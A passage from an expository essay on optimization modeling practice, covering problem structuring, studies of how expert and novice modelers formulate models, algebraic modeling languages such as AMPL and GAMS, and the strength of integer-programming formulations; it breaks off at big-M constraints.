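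The officials settled on three start times, down from as many as 18. They also had many neighboring elementary schools end the day at the same time so that teachers could train together. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the team's paper on the project, reports that all 133 schools changed their times in 2021, saving more than $5 million a year. A majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a later survey approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

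The team's explanation is that policymakers understand the goals but cannot solve the scheduling problem, while researchers can solve it but lack the policy knowledge. In their mathematical model, making the two groups less dependent on each other helps more than making either group faster. They therefore recommend investing in interactive tools ahead of faster algorithms, although their own tool needed a fast algorithm to be interactive.

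San Francisco had other advantages. A new state law required later starts for older students, and the schools were teaching online that year, so families' routines had already broken down. Boston had neither advantage, and two cities are too few to tell how much the spreadsheet contributed.

Researchers are now trying to add language models to this kind of process. *Optimization Meets Participation* deals with the zones that determine which San Francisco schools a child can attend. Planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible map, and the researchers note that imposing everyone's ideal constraints often leaves no feasible map. They propose that people look at possible maps, revise their preferences with a language model's help, and decide which constraints to relax. The system would do part of a facilitator's job, going further than software that only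 asks clarifying questions about a finished request. It would still miss the preferences of families who do not take part.

### Whether problem structuring works

Most of the evidence for problem structuring methods consists of case reports. In a 2004 review, John Mingers and Jonathan Rosenhead gathered published applications in areas such as information systems and health services. These applications show that organizations use the methods. They are weaker evidence that the methods help, because the people who ran a project usually wrote the report, and no similar group worked on the same problem without the methods. *The Fact-Net Model*, published in 1986, compared three ways of diagnosing a problem, but only on a single case, and its authors had invented one of the three.

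Checkland acknowledged early on that his methodology is hard to evaluate, because users who say it worked can't know whether an improvised approach would have worked better, and those who say it failed may have used it badly. Critics add that results depend on the facilitator, which makes a project hard to replicate. Some also suspect that the methods only codify what intelligent practitioners do anyway, a view that Pidd considers too simple.

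Defenders reply that the critics are asking for the wrong kind of proof. Rosenhead used the philosopher Donald Schön's contrast between a high ground of tidy technical problems and a swamp containing the problems people care about most. On this view, researchers who insist on laboratory standards will stay on the high ground. Eden doubted that experiments on students with nothing at stake could reveal much about managers whose careers depend on the outcome. Mingers argued in 2011 that soft OR had matured in Britain while leading American journals published almost none of it, so its scarcity in those journals was poor evidence against it. In a 2012 paper that put the methods "in the dock", Fran Ackermann defended them for helping groups manage complexity and reconcile different perspectives.

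For the reasons given in these replies, a controlled trial of a whole project would be difficult, but smaller tests are possible. Researchers could give many groups the same case, divide important facts among each group's members, and count how many facts each group uncovers with and without a method. This would test the claim that matters most to a modeler, that the methods bring out things a client would otherwise leave unsaid, though it would not measure commitment or trust.

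### When not to optimize

A consultant interviewed by Lawless and colleagues asks clients at the start, "how are we going to measure that we've delivered value?" If the people with a say give incompatible answers, a single optimum will favor one of them while appearing neutral. Pidd warns that analysts can use rationality as a weapon by treating anyone who disagrees with the result as irrational. A model can still show what each option would cost, as one did in San Francisco, while an accountable body makes the choice.

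In other cases, changing the arrangement that causes the problem works better than optimizing within it. Ackoff liked to tell of a city where bus drivers earned bonuses for keeping to the timetable, while conductors held up crowded buses to finish collecting fares. Someone noticed that the city had more buses than stops at rush hour, so the conductors collected fares at the stops instead. An analyst who kept the existing arrangement might have searched for the bonus rates that caused the least conflict.

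## How experts and beginners build models

Once people agree on what to decide, someone has to turn the agreement into variables, an objective and constraints. The practitioners interviewed for the 2025 study described this work from memory, so their accounts may leave out much of what modelers think as they do it. Other researchers have borrowed a method from psychology, asking people to think aloud while they work on a problem and then labeling each part of the transcript by topic.

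### Twelve analysts thinking aloud

For *Insights on Modeling from a Dozen Experts* (1994), Willemain asked twelve expert modelers how they worked, and their answers stressed craft. For *Model formulation* (1995), he observed twelve skilled analysts thinking aloud as they worked on 60-minute exercises. Four of them worked all four exercises and the other eight worked one each (Waisel, Wallace and Willemain, *Using Diagrammatic Representations in Mathematical Modeling*, 1997). The exercises varied in how complex the system was and how clear the goals were.

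| | Clear goals | Vague goals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple system | Commercials: how many draft commercials to produce, when the same budget also pays for airing the final one | Admissions: an automated system for admitting graduate students, and a model to compare it with the traditional process |
| Complex system | Alumni: a forecast of donations to a university for each of the next five years | Trees: how many trees the world should plant and harvest each year |

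Willemain labeled the transcripts with five topics: the problem's context, the model's structure, its realization (turning it into something that works), its assessment, and its implementation. On average, the analysts moved through the topics in that order, which is also the textbook order. But they switched topics often, usually to or from structure, and especially between structure and assessment.

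In the workshop, an analyst with this habit might write down the two limits on hours, see that they allow 60 stools, and wonder whether anyone would buy that many. The analyst would then return to the model's structure and add a constraint on demand. According to *Visualizing Modeling Heuristics* (Waisel, Wallace and Willemain, 1999), the management scientist William Morris described model building in 1967 as alternating between changing the model and confronting it with data. In the transcripts, experts did this from minute to minute.

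The analysts had pencil and paper, and about 39% of the transcript lines related to something they were sketching. The researchers counted notes and equations as sketches, and about half of these lines concerned actual drawings. Sketch-related lines made up 34% of the transcript lines for the commercials exercise, arguably the easiest, and 45% for the trees exercise, arguably the hardest. Waisel and colleagues suggest that harder problems may require more visualization. With only 24 sessions in all, the difference could also reflect which analysts worked on which exercise.

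Their examples show how a sketch helps with assessment. One analyst working on admissions drew a ranked list of applicants, looked at it and asked, "How far down the list do you want to go?" The list had no cutoff, so he drew another sketch to define one. Another analyst drew a scoring rule in which a 6 meant admission and a 9 or 10 meant flying the applicant in for a visit. He then sketched a feedback loop from students' later success to the admissions model, apparently because he remembered that the exercise also asked for a way to evaluate the system.

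Nobody in these sessions played the client, so the analysts could check a model against the instructions and their own general knowledge but couldn't find out anything new. An analyst in that position might well question the 60 stools but would have no sales clerk to provide the figure of 40. The exercises also dealt with modeling in general, and only the commercials exercise explicitly asked for an optimum.

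### What MBA students did differently

Willemain later studied beginners with Steven Powell, who taught the course "Art of Modeling" at Dartmouth's business school. They recorded 28 MBA students working on four open-ended problems. In one, Boeing had to choose between a plane for 550 passengers and a faster one for about 350. In another, the Red Cross was considering whether to pay blood donors. The students also worked on the alumni exercise, which came with a sample report on the gifts from each graduating class.

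Powell and Willemain identified five habits in students that experts don't typically show. The students relied too heavily on the numbers in the problem, took shortcuts to an answer, made too little use of abstract variables and relationships, managed their own progress poorly, and brainstormed when they needed a structured method.

Students can easily fall into the first three habits in the alumni exercise. They can extend the past totals by five years and stop there. A model might instead multiply the size of each class by the share of members who give and by the average gift. The university could then use the model to estimate what would happen if more people gave.

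*Teaching Novices to Model* (Willemain and Powell, OR/MS Today, 2006) adds that beginners often settle on one approach too early and follow it uncritically, while experts consider several and keep checking their progress against the client's needs and the deadline. However, the students had 30 minutes for an exercise and the experts had 60. The shorter time limit may explain some of the difference, since it gave students more reason to take shortcuts and less chance to try a second approach.

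### Linear programs from the textbook

Textbook linear programs, unlike open-ended exercises, have a single correct answer. In *Imposing Structure on Linear Programming Problems*, Orlikowski and Dhar (1986) asked two experts (a professor and a graduate student) and three beginners (graduate students who had passed at least one introductory course) to formulate five simple textbook problems without solving them. All 15 of the beginners' formulations were wrong.

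In one problem, an airline buys jet fuel for four airports from three oil companies. The table gives the cost per gallon of each company's fuel at each airport.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Gallons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 110,000 |
| Airport 2 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 220,000 |
| Airport 3 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 330,000 |
| Airport 4 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 440,000 |
| Gallons available | 275,000 | 555,000 | 660,000 | |

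One beginner proposed supplying a single airport first, then looking for the next lowest price, and so on. Suppose the airline takes the airports in order and buys each one the cheapest fuel left. Airport 2 uses most of company A's supply. After airport 4 takes what remains from C and A, it still needs 55,000 gallons, which it must buy from B at 13. This plan costs 8,580,000 in total. If airport 2 had bought 55,000 gallons from B instead of A, it would have paid 1 more per gallon, but airport 4 could have used A's fuel and saved 2 per gallon. That swap gives the optimal plan, which costs 8,525,000. A linear program finds it because it chooses all the purchases together.

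The expert didn't write the right model at once either. The first attempt had a variable for the amount bought from each company, which cannot show where the fuel goes. The expert then recognized a "transportation problem", a standard type in which goods go from several sources to several destinations, and gave the variable two subscripts. With x_ij as the gallons that company i supplies to airport j, c_ij as the cost per gallon, s_i as company i's supply and d_j as airport j's need, the model is:

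```
minimize     Σ_i Σ_j c_ij x_ij
subject to   Σ_j x_ij ≤ s_i     for each company i
             Σ_i x_ij ≥ d_j     for each airport j
             x_ij ≥ 0
```

The experts recognized standard problem types, chose subscripted variables and checked units. In another problem, the task was to find the cheapest mix of advertising that would reach several audiences. An expert saw that it resembled blending ingredients, since each medium contributes some exposure to each audience. A beginner called it "an advertising problem", added up the exposure of three audiences and required the sum to be no more than the total money, which makes no sense because exposure and money have different units.

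Three students are too few to show how often beginners fail, and Orlikowski and Dhar don't report how many of the experts' models were correct. Their problems also favor anyone who has learned the standard problem types, while complex real problems, as they point out, typically combine several types.

Larger groups make some of the same mistakes. *A Translation Approach To Teaching Linear Program Formulation* (Stevens and Palocsay, 2004) describes a 1981 experiment in which first-year college students had to write an equation for a school with six students for every professor. Only 63% of the engineering students and 43% of the non-science majors got it right. Most of the others wrote 6S = P, which makes the professors outnumber the students. Some had copied the order of the words, while others had put the larger number next to the letter for the larger group. Both groups treated S as a label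 for students rather than the number of students.

Brown and Dell (2007), in *Formulating Integer Linear Programs*, see the same reversal among graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School. When each unit of X1 requires at least five units of X2, the most common wrong answer is X1 ≤ 5X2. Trying a number exposes the mistake. Three units of X1 should require 15 of X2, but the wrong constraint is satisfied by just one. Without such a test, the error can easily go unnoticed.

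### Ten experts and one prison problem

Experts may also differ from one another in how they work. In *Model development in discrete-event simulation and system dynamics*, Tako and Robinson compared ten simulation experts, who build computer models to see how a system behaves over time. Five used discrete-event simulation, which follows individuals through queues and activities, and five used system dynamics, which tracks total stocks and the flows between them.

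Each expert had 60 to 90 minutes to model the British prison population, which stood at 76,000 in the case description. Petty and serious offenders entered prison, served their sentences and left, and some returned. Tako and Robinson counted the words that each expert spent on seven topics. The averages were:

| Topic | Discrete-event modelers | System dynamics modelers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem structuring | 44 | 158 |
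| Deciding what goes in the model | 674 | 1,350 |
| Coding | 2,327 | 873 |
| Data | 869 | 514 |
| Checking that the model works | 1,109 | 253 |
| Results and experiments | 268 | 427 |
| Implementation | 8 | 48 |

People in both groups switched topics about 100 times each, or more than once a minute, so they showed the same restlessness that Willemain saw in his analysts. Checking made up about 20% of the words in one group and 7% in the other. Tako and Robinson think this difference is partly because discrete-event models are harder to code. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the type of model, so a beginner's transcript can't be marked against a single expert profile.

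The experts said very little about what the problem was, but the exercise had largely defined it for them. It included a diagram of the system, which most participants followed closely. Still, the system dynamics modelers raised wider aims, such as reducing crime or the cost of prisons to society, while the discrete-event modelers concentrated on the parts of the system and asked for more detail. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, the kind of expert a client hires may affect which questions they discuss. But each group had only five people, so the difference could come from the individuals.

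Evidence from real projects is scarcer. In *Improving the understanding of conceptual modelling*, Wang and Brooks (2007) recorded how one expert and some beginners divided their time in their simulation projects. They found several differences, but with only one expert they could not tell whether these came from expertise or personal style. Willemain's analysts had shown signs of individual styles.

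### Whether courses produce better models

Willemain's experiment and the work on MBA students described what people attended to but did not grade the models they produced. The evidence that alternating between building and assessing leads to a better model is therefore indirect. Experts do it, and they presumably build good models. The prison study comes closer to examining results. Most of its models gave similar figures for the basic scenario, apart from some mistakes in data and calculation, even though the two groups had worked very differently.

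The test of Powell's course has the same gap. In *How novices formulate models. Part II* (2007), he and Willemain report indications that the course made students act more like experts, but students might learn to sketch and to switch topics without building better models. Only four of the recorded students had taken the course. Earlier, in *OR/MS Today*, the two had called the evidence statistically weak and the improvement undramatic.

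In *Student's Approach to Linear Programming Modeling*, Dombrovskaia and Guzmán trained 56 computer science students for four sessions, then gave them five problems of increasing difficulty to model in the language AMPL. They graded the models from 0 to 100 for closeness to the ideal model, and the average scores ranged from 45 to 63. Half the students obtained a solution on the first problem, and between 21% and 34% did on each of the others. The students had more trouble with constraints than with variables or objectives.

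In Dombrovskaia and Guzmán's study, students who ran their models more often also built better ones. This fits the idea that checking helps, but it may simply reflect that students needed a working model to have any runs counted. The study counted only runs that produced a solution, and some students had none because they never got past errors in AMPL's syntax.

Another experiment tested whether teaching the standard types explicitly helps. In *Using Analogical Reasoning and Schema Formation* (1999), Murphy and Panchanadam report that presenting a conceptual framework before the examples works better than presenting it afterward or not at all. According to Stevens and Palocsay, students who learned the framework first were better at matching a new problem to a familiar one, but they did not write more correct models. They still struggled to spot constraints and express them in algebra.

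### What rules can cover

Stevens and Palocsay responded with a rule for the algebra. To find a variable's coefficient in some quantity, the student asks how much the quantity rises when the variable rises by one. In the workshop, one more table adds two machine hours, so the coefficient of x in the machine constraint is 2. Students can apply the rule without understanding the whole problem, and the teachers say it prevents many common errors in their classes.

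Brown and Dell call formulation an art that is "hard to teach, and even harder to learn", but they too have written much of it down. They collected short exercises on the constraints that students most often get wrong, such as "launch this satellite only if you have chosen a compatible booster". With 0-or-1 variables, this becomes Z1 ≤ Z2. They report that a small set of these exercises covers almost all common sources of confusion. They also require a list of every model's indices, data and variables, with units, before any of these appear in a formula.

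In each of these exercises, somebody has already stated the rule in words. Knowing how to translate a stated rule doesn't help someone find a missing one, such as the workshop's limit of 40 stools. A checklist can include a reminder to ask about demand, but only if somebody has already thought of demand.

Textbooks usually present the rest of the work as a list of stages. Waisel and colleagues regard such lists as a compromise. Experienced modelers often rely on intuition developed through years of trial and error, while a list gives beginners something simple to follow. The lists make the process look more orderly than it is, because they seldom show how often experts return to earlier stages.

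## Writing the model in a language such as GAMS or AMPL

A modeler who has written the right algebra on paper still has to get it into the solver, which cannot read it. In a 1983 paper, Fourer distinguished two forms of the same model. The modeler's form is the one people write for each other. For the workshop's limits on hours, it needs a single line, where x_p is the number of units of product p, h_ps the hours each unit takes at stage s, and b_s the hours available:

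```
Σ_p h_ps x_p ≤ b_s     for each stage s
```

The algorithm's form is the list of coefficients that a solver works from:

```
machine     tables   2
machine     stools   1
finishing   tables   1
finishing   stools   1
```

Fourer again contrasts the modeler's form of a model with the algorithm's form in *Algebraic Modeling Languages for Optimization*. The modeler's form is symbolic, general, concise and easy for other modelers to understand, while the algorithm's form is explicit, specific, long and convenient for computation. A modeler can check the algebra by reading it, but has to trace every number back to its source to check the algorithm's form.

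### Matrix generators

Even a modest model has too many coefficients for anyone to type reliably. Early modelers therefore wrote computer programs to produce the list. Mathematicians call a table of coefficients a matrix, so these programs became known as matrix generators. For the workshop's hours, the core of one would look like this:

```
for each stage s
    for each product p
        write  name(s), name(p), hours(p,s)
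```

Martin Beale explained at a 1967 symposium why this works. Practical models have a structure, and in a surprisingly wide range of applications the constraints fall into five categories and the variables into three. A program can therefore fill in the details from a few compact tables. Beale added that such programs were not always cumbersome, and said he had once written one, with one mistake in it, before breakfast on a Sunday.

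Mistakes were the main difficulty. Suppose the programmer types hours(s,p) instead of hours(p,s). If the program numbers both products and stages 1 and 2, it still runs. The list also comes out right, because the workshop's hours are the same when products and stages are swapped. Months later, the finishing time for a table rises from one hour to two. The program adds the extra hour to each stool's machine time instead, and the solver finds the optimum for the wrong hours.

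Someone who notices an odd plan has to work out whether the program, the data or the model is at fault. Fourer quotes a 1980 account of how analysts on a project at the US Federal Energy Administration did this. They printed the whole solution and gave it a "laugh test", checking that it violated no constraints and contained no outrageous values. If it failed, they paged through the printout, marking places with paper clips. Often that was not enough, and they had to print the matrix too. For a large model the two printouts could be six inches thick, although the information needed to find and fix the error took up no more than a page.

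As models grew, there weren't enough skilled debuggers to keep up. The energy project responded with PERUSE, a program that did some of the searching. Other developers designed languages for writing generators, such as Larry Haverly's MaGen, which grouped variables and constraints into classes and helped build the short coded names that solvers required. These languages prevented some low-level bugs, but the modeler still had to write a program. The laugh test also had a limit, since a plan for 60 stools would have passed it.

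### One constraint in algebra and in AMPL

An algebraic modeling language removes the need for a generator. The modeler types something close to the algebra, and software called a translator produces the coefficient list. Here is the workshop in AMPL, adapted from the steel mill in the textbook by Fourer and colleagues:

```
set PROD;                        # products
set STAGE;                       # stages of work

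param hours {PROD,STAGE} >= 0;   # hours per unit
param avail {STAGE} >= 0;        # hours available in the week
param profit {PROD};             # profit per unit
param market {PROD} >= 0;        # most that customers will take

var Make {p in PROD} >= 0, <= market[p];

maximize Total_Profit: sum {p in PROD} profit[p] * Make[p];

subject to Time {s in STAGE}:
    sum {p in PROD} hours[p,s] * Make[p] <= avail[s];
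```

A set lists the things the model is about, and a parameter (`param`) is a number supplied as data. The solver chooses the values of the variables (`var`). The last statement is the line of algebra from the start of this section. The expression in braces after `Time` means "for each stage s", so this single statement defines one constraint per stage.

The model contains none of the workshop's numbers, which go into a separate file:

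```
set PROD := tables stools;
set STAGE := machine finishing;

param hours:  machine  finishing :=
    tables       2         1
    stools       1         1 ;

param avail := machine 100  finishing 80 ;

param:      profit  market :=
    tables    30      50
    stools    20      40 ;
```

With these data, `Time` expands into two constraints. If the workshop adds benches and a painting stage, the owner adds names and numbers to the data file, and the same statement expands into three constraints with nine coefficients:

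```
Two products, two stages
  machine:     2 tables + 1 stools              ≤ 100
  finishing:   1 tables + 1 stools              ≤ 80

Three products, three stages
  machine:     2 tables + 1 stools + 3 benches  ≤ 100
  finishing:   1 tables + 1 stools + 2 benches  ≤ 80
  painting:    1 tables + 1 stools + 2 benches  ≤ 90
```

Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (1990), in *AMPL*, give a larger example, a factory that turns raw materials into products over several periods. With two materials, three products and four periods, the model expands into 14 constraints on 22 variables, which fit easily on a page. With ten materials, 30 products and 20 periods, it expands into 230 constraints on 810 variables: 20 limits on production, 10 limits on starting stocks, and 200 equations that carry each material's stock from one period to the next. If every product uses every material, the constraints have about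 7,000 coefficients, far too many to read. The model stays the same, and the data still fit on about two pages.

The translator also converts the solver's results back, so the modeler can retrieve them by the names used in the model, such as `Make`, instead of looking them up in a printout.

### From the World Bank to Bell Labs

Solvers came into use in the 1950s, but work on algebraic modeling languages began only in the 1970s (Fourer, Gay and Kernighan 2003, *Introduction*). One of the first was GAMS, which Johannes Bisschop and Alexander Meeraus developed at the World Bank. The bank's analysts constantly revised their models because they used them to explore planning questions, such as how Egypt's fertilizer industry should produce and ship its goods. In 1982 Bisschop and Meeraus argued for algebraic notation because both people and machines could read it. A machine could check that a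 model was complete and algebraically correct, and anyone who knew basic algebra could use the same text as the model's full documentation.

Other specialists were slower to accept the idea. Fourer and Michael Harrison had proposed a system that would read algebra directly, but journal reviewers wanted a thorough justification, so Fourer wrote the 1983 paper to provide one. To show that the idea was practical, he collected references to 13 existing modeling languages, seven of which could handle indexed sums and families of constraints. As he remembers it, one referee opposed the paper at first and the other opposed the revision, but never both at once, so a sympathetic editor could recommend it.

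AMPL began at Bell Labs, partly because of interest there in Narendra Karmarkar's new, faster algorithm for linear programs, as Gay recalls in *The AMPL Modeling Language*. The researchers thought people would need a convenient way to state their problems before the algorithm could be of much practical use. Fourer spent the 1985–86 academic year at the labs, and he, Gay and Brian Kernighan developed the first version. In their technical report, *AMPL* (1987), they promised to make formulating a model and working out its coefficients easier and less prone to error.

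Modeling languages could have been based on something other than algebra. *Representation Schemes for Linear Programming Models*, published in 1992, compares eight ways of writing down a linear program, including three kinds of diagrams and one based on databases. But algebra had the advantage that most people who built large models already used it.

### Keeping model, data and solver apart

In GAMS, one statement can both declare a table and fill in its numbers, which keeps a small model short. AMPL's designers preferred to separate the declaration from the data, even though the modeler then has to name each table twice. Separating them makes someone who updates the week's figures less likely to change a constraint by accident. It also lets an analyst test a model on a small data set before scaling it up, or try several models on the same data.

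The model is also independent of the solver. Fourer solves a small shipping problem with CPLEX, changes the line that names the solver, and gets the same cost of 288,503.5 from Gurobi. When solvers improve, a company can switch to a better one without rewriting its models.

The solver has to suit the model. In one of Gay's examples, AMPL looks for the cheapest set of packaged foods that supplies enough of four vitamins. The first answer is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20. Gay then requires whole numbers of packages and solves again. The solver, MINOS, cannot handle this requirement, so it prints a message that it is ignoring it and returns the same cost. CPLEX enforces the requirement and returns a plan of 43 packages of macaroni and cheese, two of chicken and one of meat loaf, for $88.44. The diet is still mostly macaroni because the model has no constraint requiring variety.

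### Modeling inside Python and Julia

Many modelers now write their models inside a general programming language. Pyomo, from Sandia National Laboratories, does this in Python, and JuMP, which graduate students at MIT created, does it in Julia. In Python, a plus sign normally adds two numbers. Pyomo gives it a second meaning for decision variables, so that `2*x + y <= 100` records a constraint for the solver instead of computing anything. JuMP's version of the workshop's `Time` constraint looks much like AMPL's:

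```
@constraint(model, [s in STAGE],
    sum(hours[p,s] * make[p] for p in PROD) <= avail[s])
```

These tools let the modeler download the data, build the model, solve it and plot the results in one program. Fourer, who helped create a competing product, finds them less natural for working with sets and says they require more low-level programming. As with the older matrix generators, if a loop in the surrounding program stops one stage early, the model lacks a constraint and no error message appears. In 2012 Fourer wrote that separating programming bugs from modeling errors was still a serious concern with these tools.

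### How CVXPY tests for convexity

CVXPY, a Python package that began at Stanford, adds a check for convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A concave function has the opposite shape, like a dome. If a modeler minimizes a convex function, or maximizes a concave one, over a region with no dents or gaps, any plan that is better than all nearby plans is the best overall. Otherwise, a solver can get stuck at a plan that is only locally best.

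Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is convex can be very hard, so by default CVXPY accepts only formulas whose convexity it can establish from a few rules. Its library records whether each basic function is convex or concave and whether it is increasing or decreasing. CVXPY applies the rules to the innermost part of a formula first and works outward. In these rules, "affine" means a linear expression plus a constant.

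| Outer function | Inner expression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, never falls | Convex | Convex |
| Convex, never rises | Concave | Convex |
| Concave, never falls | Concave | Concave |
| Concave, never rises | Convex | Concave |
| Convex or concave | Affine | Same as the outer function |

Suppose the workshop has to cut the profit on every stool by 0.1 for each stool it makes. Its profit on y stools is then y(20 − 0.1y). CVXPY rejects this formula because none of its rules covers the product of two expressions that both contain a variable. It accepts the same profit multiplied out, 20y − 0.1y². CVXPY's library lists the square as convex, and y is affine, so y² is convex. Multiplying y² by −0.1 makes it concave, and adding 20y keeps it concave.

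The rules can therefore reject a convex model. For example, √(1 + x²) is convex, but the rules reject it in this form. The square root is concave and never falls, so the table requires a concave expression inside it, and 1 + x² is convex. The modeler has to rewrite the function as the length of the vector (1, x), which CVXPY recognizes as convex. This strictness guarantees that any model that passes is convex.

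This check sometimes catches an ordinary mistake. If the modeler types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in front of 0.1y², the profit becomes convex, and CVXPY rejects the problem. But if the modeler types 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2, the formula is still concave and CVXPY accepts it.

### Which mistakes a modeling language catches

AMPL checks a model in stages. It checks the grammar and names as it reads the model. Once it has the data, it checks that every index belongs to the right set and that the numbers meet any conditions the modeler declared.

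| Mistake | What AMPL does |
|---|---|
| `make` typed for `Make` | Reports an undefined name and its location |
| `hours[s,p]` typed for `hours[p,s]` | Reports an error, because `machine` is not a product |
| −80 finishing hours | Reports an error, because the model declares `avail >= 0` |
| A market of 400 stools instead of 40 | Solves the model and plans 60 stools |
| `<= market[p]` left out | Solves the model and plans 60 stools |
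| Sales revenue entered as `profit` | Solves the model and maximizes revenue |

A matrix generator could have hidden the second mistake for months. AMPL catches it because the indices are named members of sets, and a stage cannot be used where a product is expected. The third check works only because the modeler wrote `>= 0`, and Fourer and colleagues advise including as many such conditions as possible.

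AMPL does not check units. In the steel mill model, `rate` is in tons per hour, but this is recorded only in a comment, which AMPL ignores. The time constraint has to divide tons by the rate to get hours. If the modeler multiplied instead, AMPL would give no error message, and the best weekly plan would be to make about 0.29 tons of coils and no bands, for a profit of $8.57. That plan would at least be obviously wrong. Some other languages, such as AIMMS, can check units if the modeler declares them.

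The last three mistakes in the table would be harder to spot, because 60 stools is a believable number. The translator checks the model against the rules of the language and the data against the modeler's declarations, so it can't detect a missing limit or an objective the owner doesn't want.

### How much work the languages removed

Modeling languages took over the work of converting algebra into coefficients. Before that, Fourer writes, analysts had unexpectedly spent a great deal of time maintaining and debugging the conversion program. This is testimony, but the energy project's six inches of printout support it.

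The measurements in the 1990 paper are of computer time. On a workstation of the period, AMPL took about nine minutes to translate a cash management model with 24,277 variables, and the solver then needed more than ten hours. For a small production model, translation took about 14 seconds and solving less than four. Fourer, Gay and Kernighan conclude that using AMPL should seldom more than double the computer time of any alternative. Since the language is meant to save people's time, they take this as evidence that it is likely to cost less overall. The timings establish that AMPL required only modest computer time, but measuring the hours it saved or the errors it prevented would require comparing people working with and without it.

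Later evidence fits the view that conversion stopped being a major burden. The practitioners Lawless and colleagues interviewed in the 2020s complained mostly about data. Beginners still struggle with the languages, though, as some of Dombrovskaia and Guzmán's students did with AMPL's syntax.

The languages also help somewhat, though indirectly, in finding missing constraints. Fourer describes a project as a loop in which the analyst formulates, solves, shows the client the results and revises. When a revision takes minutes instead of days, the sales clerk sees the 60-stool plan sooner, and the analyst can correct it by adding a few words to the model and a column to the data.

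The modeler still has to do some of the translation. Fourer noted in 2012 that people who asked for help with modeling languages were still too often told, "First define some additional zero-one variables". A rule such as "use this route for at least 500 units or not at all" is easy to say, but in the standard form it requires a new zero-one variable and two constraints. According to AMPL's *steel.mod* page, the language now reformulates some high-level constructs automatically.

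## Choosing among equivalent integer formulations

Modelers can usually translate a yes-or-no rule into zero-one variables in several correct ways, and some of the resulting models take far longer to solve than others. Brown and Dell describe a port where each ship may spend two consecutive months in a dry dock that holds at most four ships. Their students usually define a variable that equals 1 if a ship is in the dock during a given month. That makes the limit of four easy to write, but the model then needs more constraints to keep each ship's two months together. Brown and Dell instead let the variable equal 1 if a ship starts its stay in a given month, and count the ship toward the limit in that month and the next. The students' version often takes longer to solve.

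In *IP Reference guide for integer programming formulations*, a handout for MIT students, Orlin warns that the simplest formulation is not the best. The best formulations solve quickly, and these generally have an LP relaxation that gives a good bound.

### Ten sites and ten customers

Suppose a company has ten customers and could open a site next to each of them. Opening a site costs 10. Serving the customer next to an open site is free, and serving any other customer costs 3. If the company opens k sites, it pays 10k for the sites and 3 for each of the 10 − k customers without one, or 30 + 7k in total. The best plan is to open one site, for a total cost of 37.

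In the integer program, y_j is 1 if site j opens and 0 if it doesn't, and x_ij is the share of customer i's orders that site j supplies. Each customer's shares must add up to 1. The model also has to stop closed sites from supplying anyone. One constraint per site is enough:

```
Σ_i x_ij ≤ 10 y_j     for each site j
```

A closed site can then supply nothing, and an open one can supply all ten customers. This is the aggregated version. The disaggregated version has a constraint for every pair of a customer and a site, 100 in all:

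```
x_ij ≤ y_j            for each customer i and site j
```

When every y_j is 0 or 1, both versions allow the same plans. They differ once the solver drops that requirement to get the LP relaxation.

In the aggregated relaxation, the solver can open a tenth of every site. Each tenth has room for one whole customer, so every site can serve its own customer for free. The total cost is therefore 10, the cost of opening ten tenths of a site. No fractional plan is cheaper, because adding the ten constraints shows that the y_j must total at least 1.

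In the disaggregated relaxation, a tenth of a site can supply at most a tenth of any customer's orders. Let Y be the sum of the y_j. The ten customers together get at most Y customers' worth of orders from their own sites, so they get at least 10 − Y from other sites, at a cost of 3 each. The total cost is therefore at least 10Y + 3(10 − Y) = 30 + 7Y. Y is at least 1, because any one customer's shares add up to 1 and each share is at most the corresponding y_j. The relaxation therefore costs at least 37, which is the cost of the best real plan.

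These optimal values, 10 and 37, are the two versions' lower bounds on the cost of any whole-number plan. The disaggregated formulation is stronger because its relaxation rules out fractional solutions that the aggregated one allows.

A stronger bound lets branch-and-bound discard branches sooner. With the disaggregated version, the bound is 37 before any branching, so the solver can stop as soon as it has a plan that costs 37. With the aggregated version, the bound starts at 10. Closing one site raises it only to 13, and closing eight raises it to 34, still below 37, so the solver must keep branching. Even if it starts with the best plan, plain branch-and-bound on the aggregated version has to solve 179 relaxations to prove that no plan is cheaper. With 20 sites and 20 customers, it has to solve more than 6,000, while the disaggregated version still needs only one.

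### The convex hull and extra variables

If we draw every whole-number plan as a point, the convex hull is the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all the points. Its corners are whole-number plans, so a linear program over the hull has a whole-number optimum at a corner, and no relaxation can give a better bound. Vielma (2015), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques*, calls a formulation "sharp" if its relaxation describes the convex hull exactly. Finding a sharp formulation of an entire problem is normally harder than solving the problem, so modelers look for sharp formulations of its parts.

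Even for a small part of a model, describing the convex hull may need a huge number of constraints. In an example adapted from Vielma, an operator may adjust only one of several controls, by up to one unit in either direction. Let y_i be 1 if the operator chooses control i. In a straightforward model, if y_i is 1, the change to every other control must be 0. With three controls, the relaxation allows each y_i to be 1/3 and each control to move by 2/3 of a unit. The total movement is then 2 units, although the operator can actually move the controls by at most 1.

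The convex hull limits the total movement to 1, whatever the direction of each change. Written with the x_i alone, this takes one inequality for every combination of plus and minus signs, which means eight for three controls and more than a million for 20. Using the y_i makes it much shorter:

```
−y_i ≤ x_i ≤ y_i      for each control i
Σ_i y_i = 1
```

For 20 controls, that is 40 inequalities and one equation. A model that uses additional variables in this way is called an extended formulation.

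Extra variables do not always help this much. Fast algorithms can find the best way to divide an even number of people into pairs, but Vielma cites a proof by Thomas Rothvoß that the size of every sharp formulation of this problem grows faster than any polynomial in the number of people.

A modeler can avoid this if the linear program does not have to describe the original convex hull. A compiler from earlier research turns any polynomial-time algorithm into a linear program of polynomial size, in effect by writing constraints for every line of code at every time step. The resulting programs are so large that they are hard to solve. Khosravi and Bremner's *Efficient Compilation of Algorithms into Compact Linear Programs* (2025) reduces their size by a factor of up to 25 by working out when each line could run and omitting the constraints for all other time steps.

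### Choosing the constant in a big-M constraint

Here are the two constraints for the rule at the end of the previous section, "use this route for at least 500 units or not at all", where z is the zero-one variable and x is the number of units:

```
x ≥ 500 z
x ≤ M z
```

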